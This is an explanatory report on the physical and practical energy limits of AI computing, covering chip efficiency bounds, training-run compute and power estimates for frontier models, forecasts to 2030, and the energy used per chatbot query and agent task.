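The physicist Rolf Landauer published this result in 1961. It means that one joule can erase at most 3.5×10^20 bits, a figure *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses as the ultimate ceiling for computing. An H100 uses about 7×10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

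The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one FLOP involves many bit operations. An AND gate, for instance, takes two bits and outputs one, so it loses information. Even a 4-bit multiplier needs 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, or about 300 transistors. Ho and colleagues assume that at least 30 transistors switch in each operation. If each switch used exactly the Landauer minimum, one zettaFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic would take at least 86 watts.

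No practical chip could run that close to the bound, because random thermal motion would keep flipping a bit held by an energy barrier of only kT ln 2. Storing the bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and an ordinary transistor loses nearly all of that energy as heat each time it switches.

### The limit for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how far today's standard technology, called CMOS, could go. Their model adds the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires between them:

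energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × V²).

They assume one wire per switch and leave out leakage, which they calculate will be negligible in most cases. The ranges below are for the best possible chip. The last column gives rough values for current chips, with the number of switches worked out from the H100's transistor count.

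| Input, for one 4-bit operation | Best case | Worst case | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3×10^-20 J | 10^-18 J | 10^-16 J or more |
| Number of switches | 30 | 3,000 | about 900 |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2×10^-11 F | 2×10^-10 F | 2×10^-10 F |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 240 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.7 V |

Transistors could in theory run on as little as 0.036 volts, but they would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect the error correction this requires to cancel out the energy savings.

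They drew random values from these ranges many times, allowing for unknown correlations between the inputs. The central estimate was 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules) per operation. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9×10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. They see a 50% chance that improvement will stop at or below that level.

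The central estimate is that chips could become about 140 times more efficient than Blackwell in 16-bit arithmetic and 560 times more efficient in 4-bit. The 4-bit figure is higher because switching from 16-bit to 4-bit makes real chips only four times more efficient, not 16 times.

Much of this headroom depends on transistors and voltages that the chip industry does not expect for a long time. The industry roadmap cited by Ho and colleagues projects that the spacing of transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, with 0.6 volts and no improvement in wire capacitance. With those values and its middle value of 300 switches, the model gives a chip only 11 times as efficient as the H100. That is an improvement of 17% a year over the 15 years from 2022, well below either trend for AI chips.

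Memory could be an even tighter limit. The model includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. If an H100's arithmetic took no energy but the chip kept reading memory at full speed, at 5 pJ per bit, it would still draw 136 watts, making it five times more efficient rather than 207 times. To improve further, engineers would have to reduce the energy used to access memory or reuse each number more often. Rubin reads memory at 22 terabytes a second, almost three times as fast as Blackwell. At 5 pJ per bit, that would take 880 watts, up to half of the chip's power.

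Ho and colleagues estimate the limit for CMOS at 0.21 fJ for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit one. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites them for a much higher floor of about 100 fJ per operation and concludes that further progress needs new devices and materials. In Ho and colleagues' paper, however, 100 fJ is the top of the range for switching a single gate today. Rubin, at its peak speed, already uses only 51–66 fJ per 4-bit operation.

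### What this means for a zettascale machine

The table converts these efficiencies into the power needed for one zettaFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, using the same ratio of 2.44 watts of site power per watt of GPU power.

| Case | GPU power | Site power |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 480 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Four more years at 26–40% a year | 125–190 MW | 0.3–0.5 GW |
| Roadmap values for 2037 | 66 MW | 160 MW |
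| CMOS limit, central estimate | 3.4 MW | 8 MW |
| CMOS limit, one standard deviation either way | 0.7–17 MW | 2–42 MW |

At the efficiency limit for 4-bit arithmetic, the whole site would need about 0.5 MW by the central estimate, compared with at least 120 MW using Rubin.

The site figures hold only if servers, networks and cooling improve as fast as the GPUs. In a GB200 site, the network and the server parts other than GPUs, with their share of the cooling, account for 43% of the power. If these did not improve, a zettascale site would still draw 0.5 GW even if its GPUs used no energy.

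The possible gains outside the chip are small. EPRI estimates that eliminating server overhead would at most halve power use, and that Google could save only about 9% on cooling and electrical losses. Large training runs typically use 30–40% of their chips' peak speed, so perfect utilization would let them do about 2.5 times as much work.

The CMOS limit is too far away to slow AI in this decade. EPRI calculates that even if chips could become only 50 times more efficient, near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, reaching the limit would take 10 years if efficiency grew 50% a year and 15 years if it grew 30%. Progress could slow well before chips reach the limit, as it did when Dennard scaling ended.

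### Other kinds of hardware

Ho and colleagues' limit does not apply to reversible, analog or photonic computing, or to superconducting circuits. Each avoids one of the drawbacks of an ordinary chip but adds others.

Reversible computing recovers the energy stored in a circuit instead of turning it into heat. When the voltage changes gradually, the energy lost is inversely proportional to the time the change takes, so a circuit that switches ten times more slowly wastes about a tenth as much. The circuit must also avoid erasing its intermediate results, which takes extra gates and memory. In principle, reversible computing can use less energy than Landauer's bound, which applies only to erased information. But it needs many more chips for the same speed, and chips already cost AI companies far more than electricity. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rework circuits substantially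 to synchronize their signals.

Analog chips are designed to reduce the energy used to move data. They store a model's weights as electrical conductances and apply the inputs as voltages. Each current is the product of a voltage and a conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the memory itself does the multiplication and addition. Electrical noise limits the precision, though neural networks tolerate a good deal of it. The larger problem is that converting signals between analog and digital form at each step can use up much of the energy saved.

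Photonic chips have a similar conversion problem. Light carries data over long distances with little loss, which makes it attractive for links between chips. Using it for arithmetic is harder, because a computer generally has to convert the results back into electrical signals to store them.

Superconducting circuits lose almost no energy in their wires but work only at a few degrees above absolute zero. Moving one joule of heat from a chip at 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 74 joules of work, and real refrigerators need several times more. Even with an ideal refrigerator, a superconducting chip would have to use less than 0.14 fJ per operation to beat the roughly 10 fJ of Nvidia's 4-bit test chip. Landauer's bound on the heat released by erasing a bit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved.

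*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 1–100 fJ per operation for hardware beyond digital CMOS, 100 to 10,000 times below its estimate for whole systems today. Nvidia's test chip is already within that range for its arithmetic alone, and so is Ho and colleagues' estimate of what CMOS could reach in 16-bit arithmetic. New hardware therefore has to beat the digital chips on sale when it is ready, not just today's GPUs, with memory, signal conversion and cooling included. In the 2026 Singapore lecture, Dally said that computing without silicon was not yet competitive. Nvidia has an interest in that view, but its test chip provides some support for it.

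## How much compute and power does it take to train a frontier model?

The largest training run with a public estimate produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The run used about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, nearly twice as much as Grok 4's, on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips. A site needs about 0.3 GW to run that many chips at full load. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4–16 GW.

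### How analysts estimate training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, it multiplies each of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, by an input and adds up the results. That takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about 4 more, so for the whole run

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

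Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those.

Most frontier developers keep both numbers secret. Analysts then work from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

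According to EPRI, xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s, possibly for around 120 days. At 40% utilization, that comes to 10^5 × 0.989×10^15 × 0.4 × 1.04×10^7 seconds ≈ 4.1×10^26 FLOP, close to EPRI's figure of roughly 4×10^26.

The accuracy of the hardware method depends on the estimate of utilization. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s for about 90 days. At 40% utilization, that would be 4.9×10^25 FLOP, 30% more than the parameter rule gives. The two methods would agree at 31% utilization. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures.

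Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore double its recorded compute with the same chips, power and number of days.

The parameter rule describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now follow pretraining with substantial reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so reinforcement learning needs up to 8 FLOP per parameter for each token.

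Reinforcement learning also keeps the chips less busy than pretraining does, because much of the work is inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilization of 15–35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. With either range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes more chip time, and so more energy, than a FLOP of pretraining, often several times more.

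### The largest known runs

The table shows some of the largest runs and a few earlier ones for comparison. The power figures are for the whole cluster at full load. The figures for Llama and GPT-6 Astra are the number of chips multiplied by 1.5 kW per H100 or 2.93 kW per Blackwell chip.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2×10^25 | 22 MW |
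| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4×10^25 | 24 MW |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2×10^26, very uncertain | – |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4×10^26 | 150 MW |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 150–300 MW |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4×10^26 | 290 MW or more |

The compute figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch AI's database via Our World in Data. The chip count comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The article also describes the 100,000 chips as server racks, which must be a mistake, since that many racks would hold 7.2 million chips and draw 13 GW.

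Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. EPRI's forecast uses a factor of 4.2 per year, the growth rate since 2018 for models that were among the ten largest when released.

The compute used for the largest known training run has grown much more slowly recently. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in July 2026, a year after its release, and the increase from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra amounts to growth of 1.7 times a year. If compute had grown 4.2 times a year, the largest run in September 2026 would have taken about 2.7×10^27 FLOP, nearly three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

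According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT generation before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the previous one, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. In 2025, OpenAI trained a smaller model instead, after GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people. Even GPT-6 Astra, a year later, falls just short of 10^27 FLOP.

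But the slowdown in the record could also reflect missing data. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic, which is not in that group, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP.

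Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. Each range should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Grade | Typical basis | Range | What an estimate of 10^26 FLOP could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Chips and training time from the developer's technical paper | ±3 times | 3×10^25 to 3×10^26 |
| Likely | A detailed leak, or the size of a known data center | ±10 times | 10^25 to 10^27 |
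| Speculative | Comparison with models of similar ability | ±31 times | 3×10^24 to 3×10^27 |

GPT-6 Astra falls below the trend by about as much as the error allowed in the best grade, so the shortfall is weak evidence on its own.

Estimates in the lowest grade often infer a model's compute from that of other models with similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI used this method for several models whose developers had disclosed too little. The method can overestimate compute because algorithms keep getting more efficient. EPRI cites an estimate that developers of language models need a third as much compute each year as the year before to get the same result. Comparing a new model with one from a year earlier could therefore overstate its compute threefold, and by more if its developer is unusually efficient.

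### From compute to power

The energy for a run is its compute divided by the number of useful operations the site performs per joule. Spreading that energy over the length of the run gives the power:

power = compute ÷ (duration × useful FLOP per joule).

An H100 at 40% utilization does about 0.4×10^15 useful FLOP/s. With its share of the server, network and cooling, it needs about 1.5 kW, so

0.4×10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 1,500 W ≈ 2.7×10^11 FLOP per joule.

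For a run the size of Grok 4,

5×10^26 FLOP ÷ (2.7×10^11 FLOP per joule) ≈ 1.9×10^15 J ≈ 520 GWh.

If the run lasts 100 days, it draws 217 MW and uses about 145,000 H100s. Over 200 days, it would need half the chips and power but the same energy.

Epoch AI has its own estimate for Grok 4, which is 40% lower. It starts with 246 million H100-hours at 0.7 kW each. It then multiplies by 2.03 for the other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and by 3/4 because clusters draw about three quarters of their peak power on average during training:

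246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 3/4 ≈ 315 GWh, which Epoch AI gives as 310.

| | Calculation at 1.5 kW | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 347 million | 246 million |
| Average power per H100 | 1.5 kW | 1.28 kW |
| Energy | 520 GWh | 310 GWh |

Power per chip accounts for the smaller part of the gap, a factor of 1.17. The first calculation used 1.5 kW per H100. Epoch AI's factors give 1.7 kW at full load, but adjusting for average draw lowers this to 1.28 kW.

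The remaining factor of 1.41 comes from the chip-hours. To do 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, each H100 would have to sustain 57% of its dense 16-bit peak, well above the usual 30–40%. Perhaps xAI did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak. The compute or chip-hour estimate could also easily be wrong, since Epoch AI based both largely on vague public statements from xAI. At 40% utilization and Epoch AI's power per chip, the run would have used about 440 GWh.

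Comparisons with everyday energy use can mislead. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* equates the energy used to train Grok 4 with a year's use by a town of 4,000 Americans, counting all the energy Americans use, including gasoline and industrial fuel. The same 310 GWh would supply household electricity to about 29,000 American homes for a year.

The same method gives a rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 Blackwell chips perform 10^20 useful FLOP/s and would finish 9.4×10^26 FLOP in 109 days. At three quarters of full load, they would use about 570 GWh. OpenAI has not disclosed the length of the run, and using 8-bit arithmetic for part of it would reduce the time and energy needed.

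### Experiments use more than the final run

These figures cover only the run that produces the released model. Before that run, researchers test ideas at various scales, generate training data with other models, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, the estimates were 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax.

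The Chinese figures exist because both companies went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their compute spending. Denain and Wu took the models that each company released about a quarter after the spending, estimated each model's training compute and converted it to dollars at $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The results are rough, partly because a single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total and its compute is largely a guess. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%.

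These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job. The final runs' share of energy is probably between their shares of spending and FLOP, since idle chips still draw some power.

If final training runs take a tenth of the energy used for research and development, a company that uses 310 GWh on a final run uses about 3 TWh in total. xAI probably used less than that on Grok 4. Colossus would have used only 2.2 TWh even if it had drawn 300 MW for all ten months between its opening and Grok 4's release, and some of that energy went to Grok 3. Either the final run was an unusually large part of xAI's total, or xAI also used other data centers.

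### The forecast for 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI built their forecast from the same relation between compute, duration and efficiency, applied to growth rates. Power for the largest runs had grown 2.2 times a year since 2018. This is roughly what the other trends imply:

4.5 (compute) ÷ 1.4 (efficiency) ÷ 1.4 (duration) ≈ 2.3 times a year.

EPRI's own example uses 4 for compute and 1.26 for duration and gives nearly the same answer.

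The forecast to 2030 assumes that compute keeps growing 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6–4.9, and that efficiency improves by 33–52% a year, as EPRI projects. The main change is that training runs lengthen by only 10–20% a year. At 15% a year, the longest runs would grow from 100 days to about 200 days by 2030.

Duration has to slow because a long run commits a developer to aging chips and methods. Suppose that progress multiplies the useful training a cluster can do per day by e^g each year, and that a run keeps the technology it starts with. For a run of length T that must end on a fixed date, the total is proportional to

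T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g.

Beyond that length, a competitor that starts later with better technology and finishes on the same day gets more out of its run. EPRI cites a limit of 14–15 months, which corresponds to about a 2.3-fold improvement per year. Epoch AI has since put the limit at about nine months, which would require a 3.8-fold improvement per year in this simple model. It expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

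With the middle of each range, power grows by

4.2 ÷ 1.42 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 2.6 times a year.

EPRI and Epoch AI drew random values from the ranges many times and got growth of 2.2–2.9 times a year between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Their trend line for the largest runs stood at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, below the 150 MW that Grok 3 actually needed. Five years of growth from there gives

low: 80 MW × 2.2^5 ≈ 4 GW
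middle: 80 MW × 2.6^5 ≈ 9.5 GW
high: 80 MW × 2.9^5 ≈ 16 GW.

The low end of the forecast continues the past trend. Anything higher depends on developers building bigger clusters because training runs can't get much longer. EPRI warns that developers might accept slower growth in compute instead. The effect of efficiency is also uncertain, because a company with better chips may train a larger model rather than save power. The forecast leaves out limits on electricity supply, and Epoch AI was not sure that so much growth was feasible by 2030, especially at the high end. A single run drawing 16 GW would take more than 1% of US generating capacity.

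Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, arrived at 9 GW in June 2030 by a different route. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the power of the leading machines had doubled every 13 months. From the 300 MW of xAI's Colossus in March 2025, that leads to

300 MW × 2^(63 months ÷ 13 months) ≈ 8.6 GW,

which they rounded up. The closeness to the 9.5 GW in the middle of the other forecast is partly luck. Pilz and colleagues used a slower growth rate, about 1.9 times a year, but started from nearly four times as much power. The forecasts are not independent either, since Epoch AI's researchers worked on both.

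The two figures also measure different things. The 9 GW figure is for the largest machine, while the 4–16 GW range is for the largest training run, which may use only part of a machine or be spread over several sites. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required.

### The forecasts against late 2026

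The table compares both forecasts with what companies had built or used by December 2026. The 2026 forecasts apply the growth rates above to the intervening months.

| | Largest training run | Largest machine |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for late 2026 | 0.3–0.5 GW | 0.9 GW |
| Actual, late 2026 | at least 0.29 GW (GPT-6 Astra) | about 1.7 GW (Colossus 2) |
| Forecast for 2028 | 1–2 GW | 2 GW |
| Forecast for 2030 | 4–16 GW | 9 GW |

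The largest AI machines are well ahead of projections. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading machine would reach 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1 GW of power in June 2027, but Colossus 2 had passed both by December 2026. Its power is estimated at 1.7 GW by multiplying its IT power by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual factor for cooling and losses. A factor of 1.2 would still give 1.5 GW. Epoch AI now finds that the power record for single sites doubles every ten months, compared with every 13 months in the projection.

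Colossus 2 is about 1.5 times as fast as Pilz and colleagues' trend implied for December 2026, but draws 1.6–1.9 times as much power. Part of the extra power makes up for slow progress in efficiency. Pilz and colleagues found that 16-bit FLOP/s per watt had improved by 34% a year at the leading machines, but between Colossus in March 2025 and Colossus 2 it improved by only 15–25% a year, depending on the cooling factor.

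The largest known run is only at the bottom of its forecast range, though developers have disclosed so little about their newest models that there may have been a larger one. Still, GPT-6 Astra needed about twice the power of Grok 3, which came out 19 months earlier, so power grew 1.5 times a year. If GPT-6 Astra's run lasted about 109 days, it was no longer than Grok 3's. That would fit EPRI's warning, because run duration would have stopped growing and compute growth would have slowed with it, instead of power growing faster.

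A single training run now uses a small part of the power capacity that companies have built. Training GPT-6 Astra drew 0.29 GW, about a sixth of the power of Colossus 2 and a quarter of that of Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's largest site. According to PC Gamer, there are plans to bring 400,000 chips online for GPT-6 Astra's successor. If the chips are GB200s and OpenAI uses all of them in one run, the run would draw about 1.2 GW, well within the forecast for the start of 2028.

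The power needed to train a frontier model would have to grow from GPT-6 Astra's level by a factor of 2.2 a year to reach 4 GW by the start of 2030, the same rate as from 2018 to 2025. Reaching 16 GW by then would require a factor of 3.3 a year, faster than anything in the forecast. Some companies once expected even faster growth. Early in 2025, Anthropic predicted that frontier runs would need 5 GW clusters by 2027, about 17 times what OpenAI needed for GPT-6 Astra.

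## How much energy does it take to run AI models?

A short question to a chatbot takes roughly 0.2–0.6 watt-hours (Wh), less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. An AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to finish a job, can use 100 Wh or more on one task. Running models already takes far more energy than the final training runs that produce them, but AI companies have not disclosed how they divide their electricity between running models, experiments and training.

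### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on one GB200 rack. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token.

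Arithmetic sets the speed of prefill. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the model needs

2 FLOP × 32 billion parameters × 8,000 tokens ≈ 5×10^14 FLOP,

which takes 0.7 milliseconds at the rack's peak 4-bit speed. Attention, the step that compares each token with the others, brings the total to about 1 millisecond. Memory easily keeps up, because the chips fetch each parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens. The model stores its intermediate results for the prompt, about 280 megabytes, in a "KV cache" (short for keys and values), so that it doesn't have to reread the prompt for every token it writes.

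Memory bandwidth sets the speed of decoding. For each new token, a busy rack must reread all the parameters (500 gigabytes in 4-bit form) and the user's KV cache. Reading the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's token takes less than a thousandth of that, so a rack serving one person at a time would leave its arithmetic units almost entirely idle.

Operators therefore serve many users in one batch. The rack reads the parameters once and uses them to write a token for everyone. Operators also let the rack read new prompts while it waits for memory during decoding. In an idealized calculation, the time needed to read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000 for each of B users is the longer of

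arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

Reading the parameters 1,000 times takes a fixed 869 milliseconds, and a larger batch spreads that time over more users. The rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 670,000 with 869, so if it draws the same power, each token takes a sixth of the energy with the larger batch. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic limits the speed, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer.

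Speculative decoding also reduces memory traffic. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Each correct prediction avoids one full read of the large model's parameters. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size but raises total output only 1.6–2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

Caching saves work on the prompt. If a request begins with text the model has already read, such as the earlier part of a conversation, the operator can reuse the stored KV cache and skip that part of prefill. The saving is large enough that the Chinese developer DeepSeek permanently cut its price for cached text to a tenth of what it was, according to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*.

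Real racks fall short of the idealized figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of the nearly identical Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. At these rates, a rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second. A GB200 rack and its share of the network and cooling draw 211 kW at full load, so each generated token uses about 0.5 joules. A 1,000-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt uses about 0.15 Wh.

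### Energy per request

AI companies have published figures that are a little higher. Google measured its chatbot Gemini in 2025 and reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt. Because this is a median, a minority of very heavy prompts hardly affects it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh but did not explain how he got the number. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares both with Epoch AI's independent estimate of 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query. The comparison covers servers, cooling and the rest of the data center, but not the user's phone or laptop.

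Ostrovsky gives a newer figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot. The figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it does not mean that answering a question takes more energy than it did in 2025.

The main estimates for agents come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). They are based on benchmark measurements of an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model used 0.05 Wh for a text answer without reasoning and 7.6 Wh, about 150 times as much, when it first wrote out a long series of reasoning steps. The IEA assumed that a moderate agent task consists of four to six consecutive calls to this model and scaled the energy by the number of tokens. It estimated that such a task uses about 1.1 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with it.

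| Request | Energy | Method and boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Measured by Google, 2025 |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Stated by OpenAI's chief executive, 2025, no method given |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | 0.6 Wh | Estimate, 2026, includes a share of development |
| Text answer, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 Wh | Benchmark, GPUs only |
| The same with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | Benchmark, GPUs only |
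| Agent task, 4–6 calls | 1.1 Wh | Modeled from the benchmark, GPUs only |
| The same with reasoning | 50 Wh | Modeled from the benchmark, GPUs only |

The IEA's figures count only the energy used by GPUs. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts the GPUs' share of a large data center's energy at 50–60%, so the true figures could be up to twice as high. At a GB200 site, where the GPUs' share is 41%, the agent task with reasoning would take about 120 Wh. Agents also search databases, run code and call other programs. Mytton points out that this work uses ordinary processors and storage, sometimes in other buildings.

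The benchmark tests models under standard conditions so that researchers can compare them. The IEA warns that these conditions do not represent an optimized commercial service. A company that runs fuller batches could use much less energy for the same task, so the 50 Wh figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

All these numbers also go out of date quickly. According to the IEA, Google reported that its energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. That implies a median prompt took about 8 Wh a year earlier. AI chips get only 30–40% more efficient a year, so most of the fall must have come from the models and the software that runs them.

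### Why agents use more

An agent works in turns. It reads a file, runs a test, and uses the result to choose what to do next. At every turn the model receives the whole history of the job again, because nothing is kept between calls except what the operator has cached.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) provides the closest thing to a public log of agentic coding traffic. A SemiAnalysis team spent more than $3 million collecting this traffic, with contexts of up to a million tokens, to test how well different chips handle it. More than 95% of the text the models received was already in the cache.

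A simple example shows where such a number comes from. Suppose an agent works for 50 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The job contains only 100,000 tokens of text, but the model receives

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens.

Only 4% of these are new, so without a cache the chips would process about 25 times as much text as the job contains. A perfect cache would avoid rereading the other 96%.

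Even with the cache, a long history takes extra energy, because the chips must read the entire KV cache from memory to write each new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache grows from 0.28 gigabytes after 8,000 tokens to 3.5 gigabytes after 100,000. Each user has a separate cache, so batching can't spread the energy of reading it across users, as it does for the parameters. The arithmetic for attention also grows with context length, roughly as the square when the model reads a prompt from the start.

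Epoch AI calculated how many tokens all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write if they ran only Kimi K2.6. With the overheads used for Blackwell sites above, those 3.4 million chips would draw about 11 GW. Dividing the power by the output gives the energy per answer:

| Prompt length | Tokens written per second, all chips | Energy per 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 0.15 Wh |
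| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 0.5 Wh |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 6 Wh |

A prompt 16 times as long takes 40 times as much energy to answer. Epoch AI assumes that the model reads every request from scratch in a single turn, so an agent with good caching would use less energy than the last row shows. In an older Epoch AI estimate, which Our World in Data also cites, energy use also grows faster than prompt length, but the figures are higher, at 2.5 Wh for 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh for 75,000 words.

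These amounts become noticeable over a working day. Ritchie imagines someone who gives an agent four tasks an hour for six hours, each using 100 Wh. That comes to 2.4 kWh, about as much as one tumble dryer cycle, or 7% of daily US electricity use per person across homes, offices and industry.

Actual use at Meta suggests a lower figure. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million each per day. If they sent 25 tokens for every one they received, models wrote nearly a million tokens a day for each employee. At 0.5 Wh per thousand written tokens, that takes a little under 0.5 kWh a day. Meta's average includes people who hardly use agents, and the calculation assumes full batches on new chips. Both lower the result, so Ritchie's figure for a heavy user may not be far off for a full-time programmer.

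### Supply and demand for tokens

The table's range of 0.5–20 billion written tokens a second is Epoch AI's estimate of what Blackwell racks could supply at the end of 2025, when they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size.

Demand is harder to measure. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, a figure that probably includes both prompts and answers. Exponential View, a research publication, estimated the total for all providers at about 5 billion a second. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year.

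Supply looked ample by this measure. If prompts are eight times as long as answers, 5 billion tokens a second include about 0.6 billion output tokens, or 3% of what the Blackwell chips could generate with prompts of that length. If every request had a 128,000-token prompt, the share would be 8%. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year, and demand would use all of these chips' capacity in roughly two to three and a half years.

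Epoch AI nevertheless thought that a shortage was close, because the average token is a poor guide to future demand. It estimated that the 14 million or so software engineers who use AI daily would need 0.2–4 billion written tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as Meta's employees do, or as heavily as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to, at up to $300 a day. With the longest prompts, the Blackwell chips could supply only 0.5 billion a second, and many of those chips also train models or run models larger than Kimi K2.6. Anthropic had already lowered its users' quotas at busy hours.

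This comparison is weakest on the demand side, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models, such as those that probably write summaries for search results. If small models produce most of the new tokens, a tenfold increase in tokens could take much less than ten times the computing.

Capacity for running agents has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The agentic inference figure uses an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), which compares chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as by FLOP/s. Since memory limits decoding, a chip with faster memory can generate more tokens even if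 its arithmetic is no faster.

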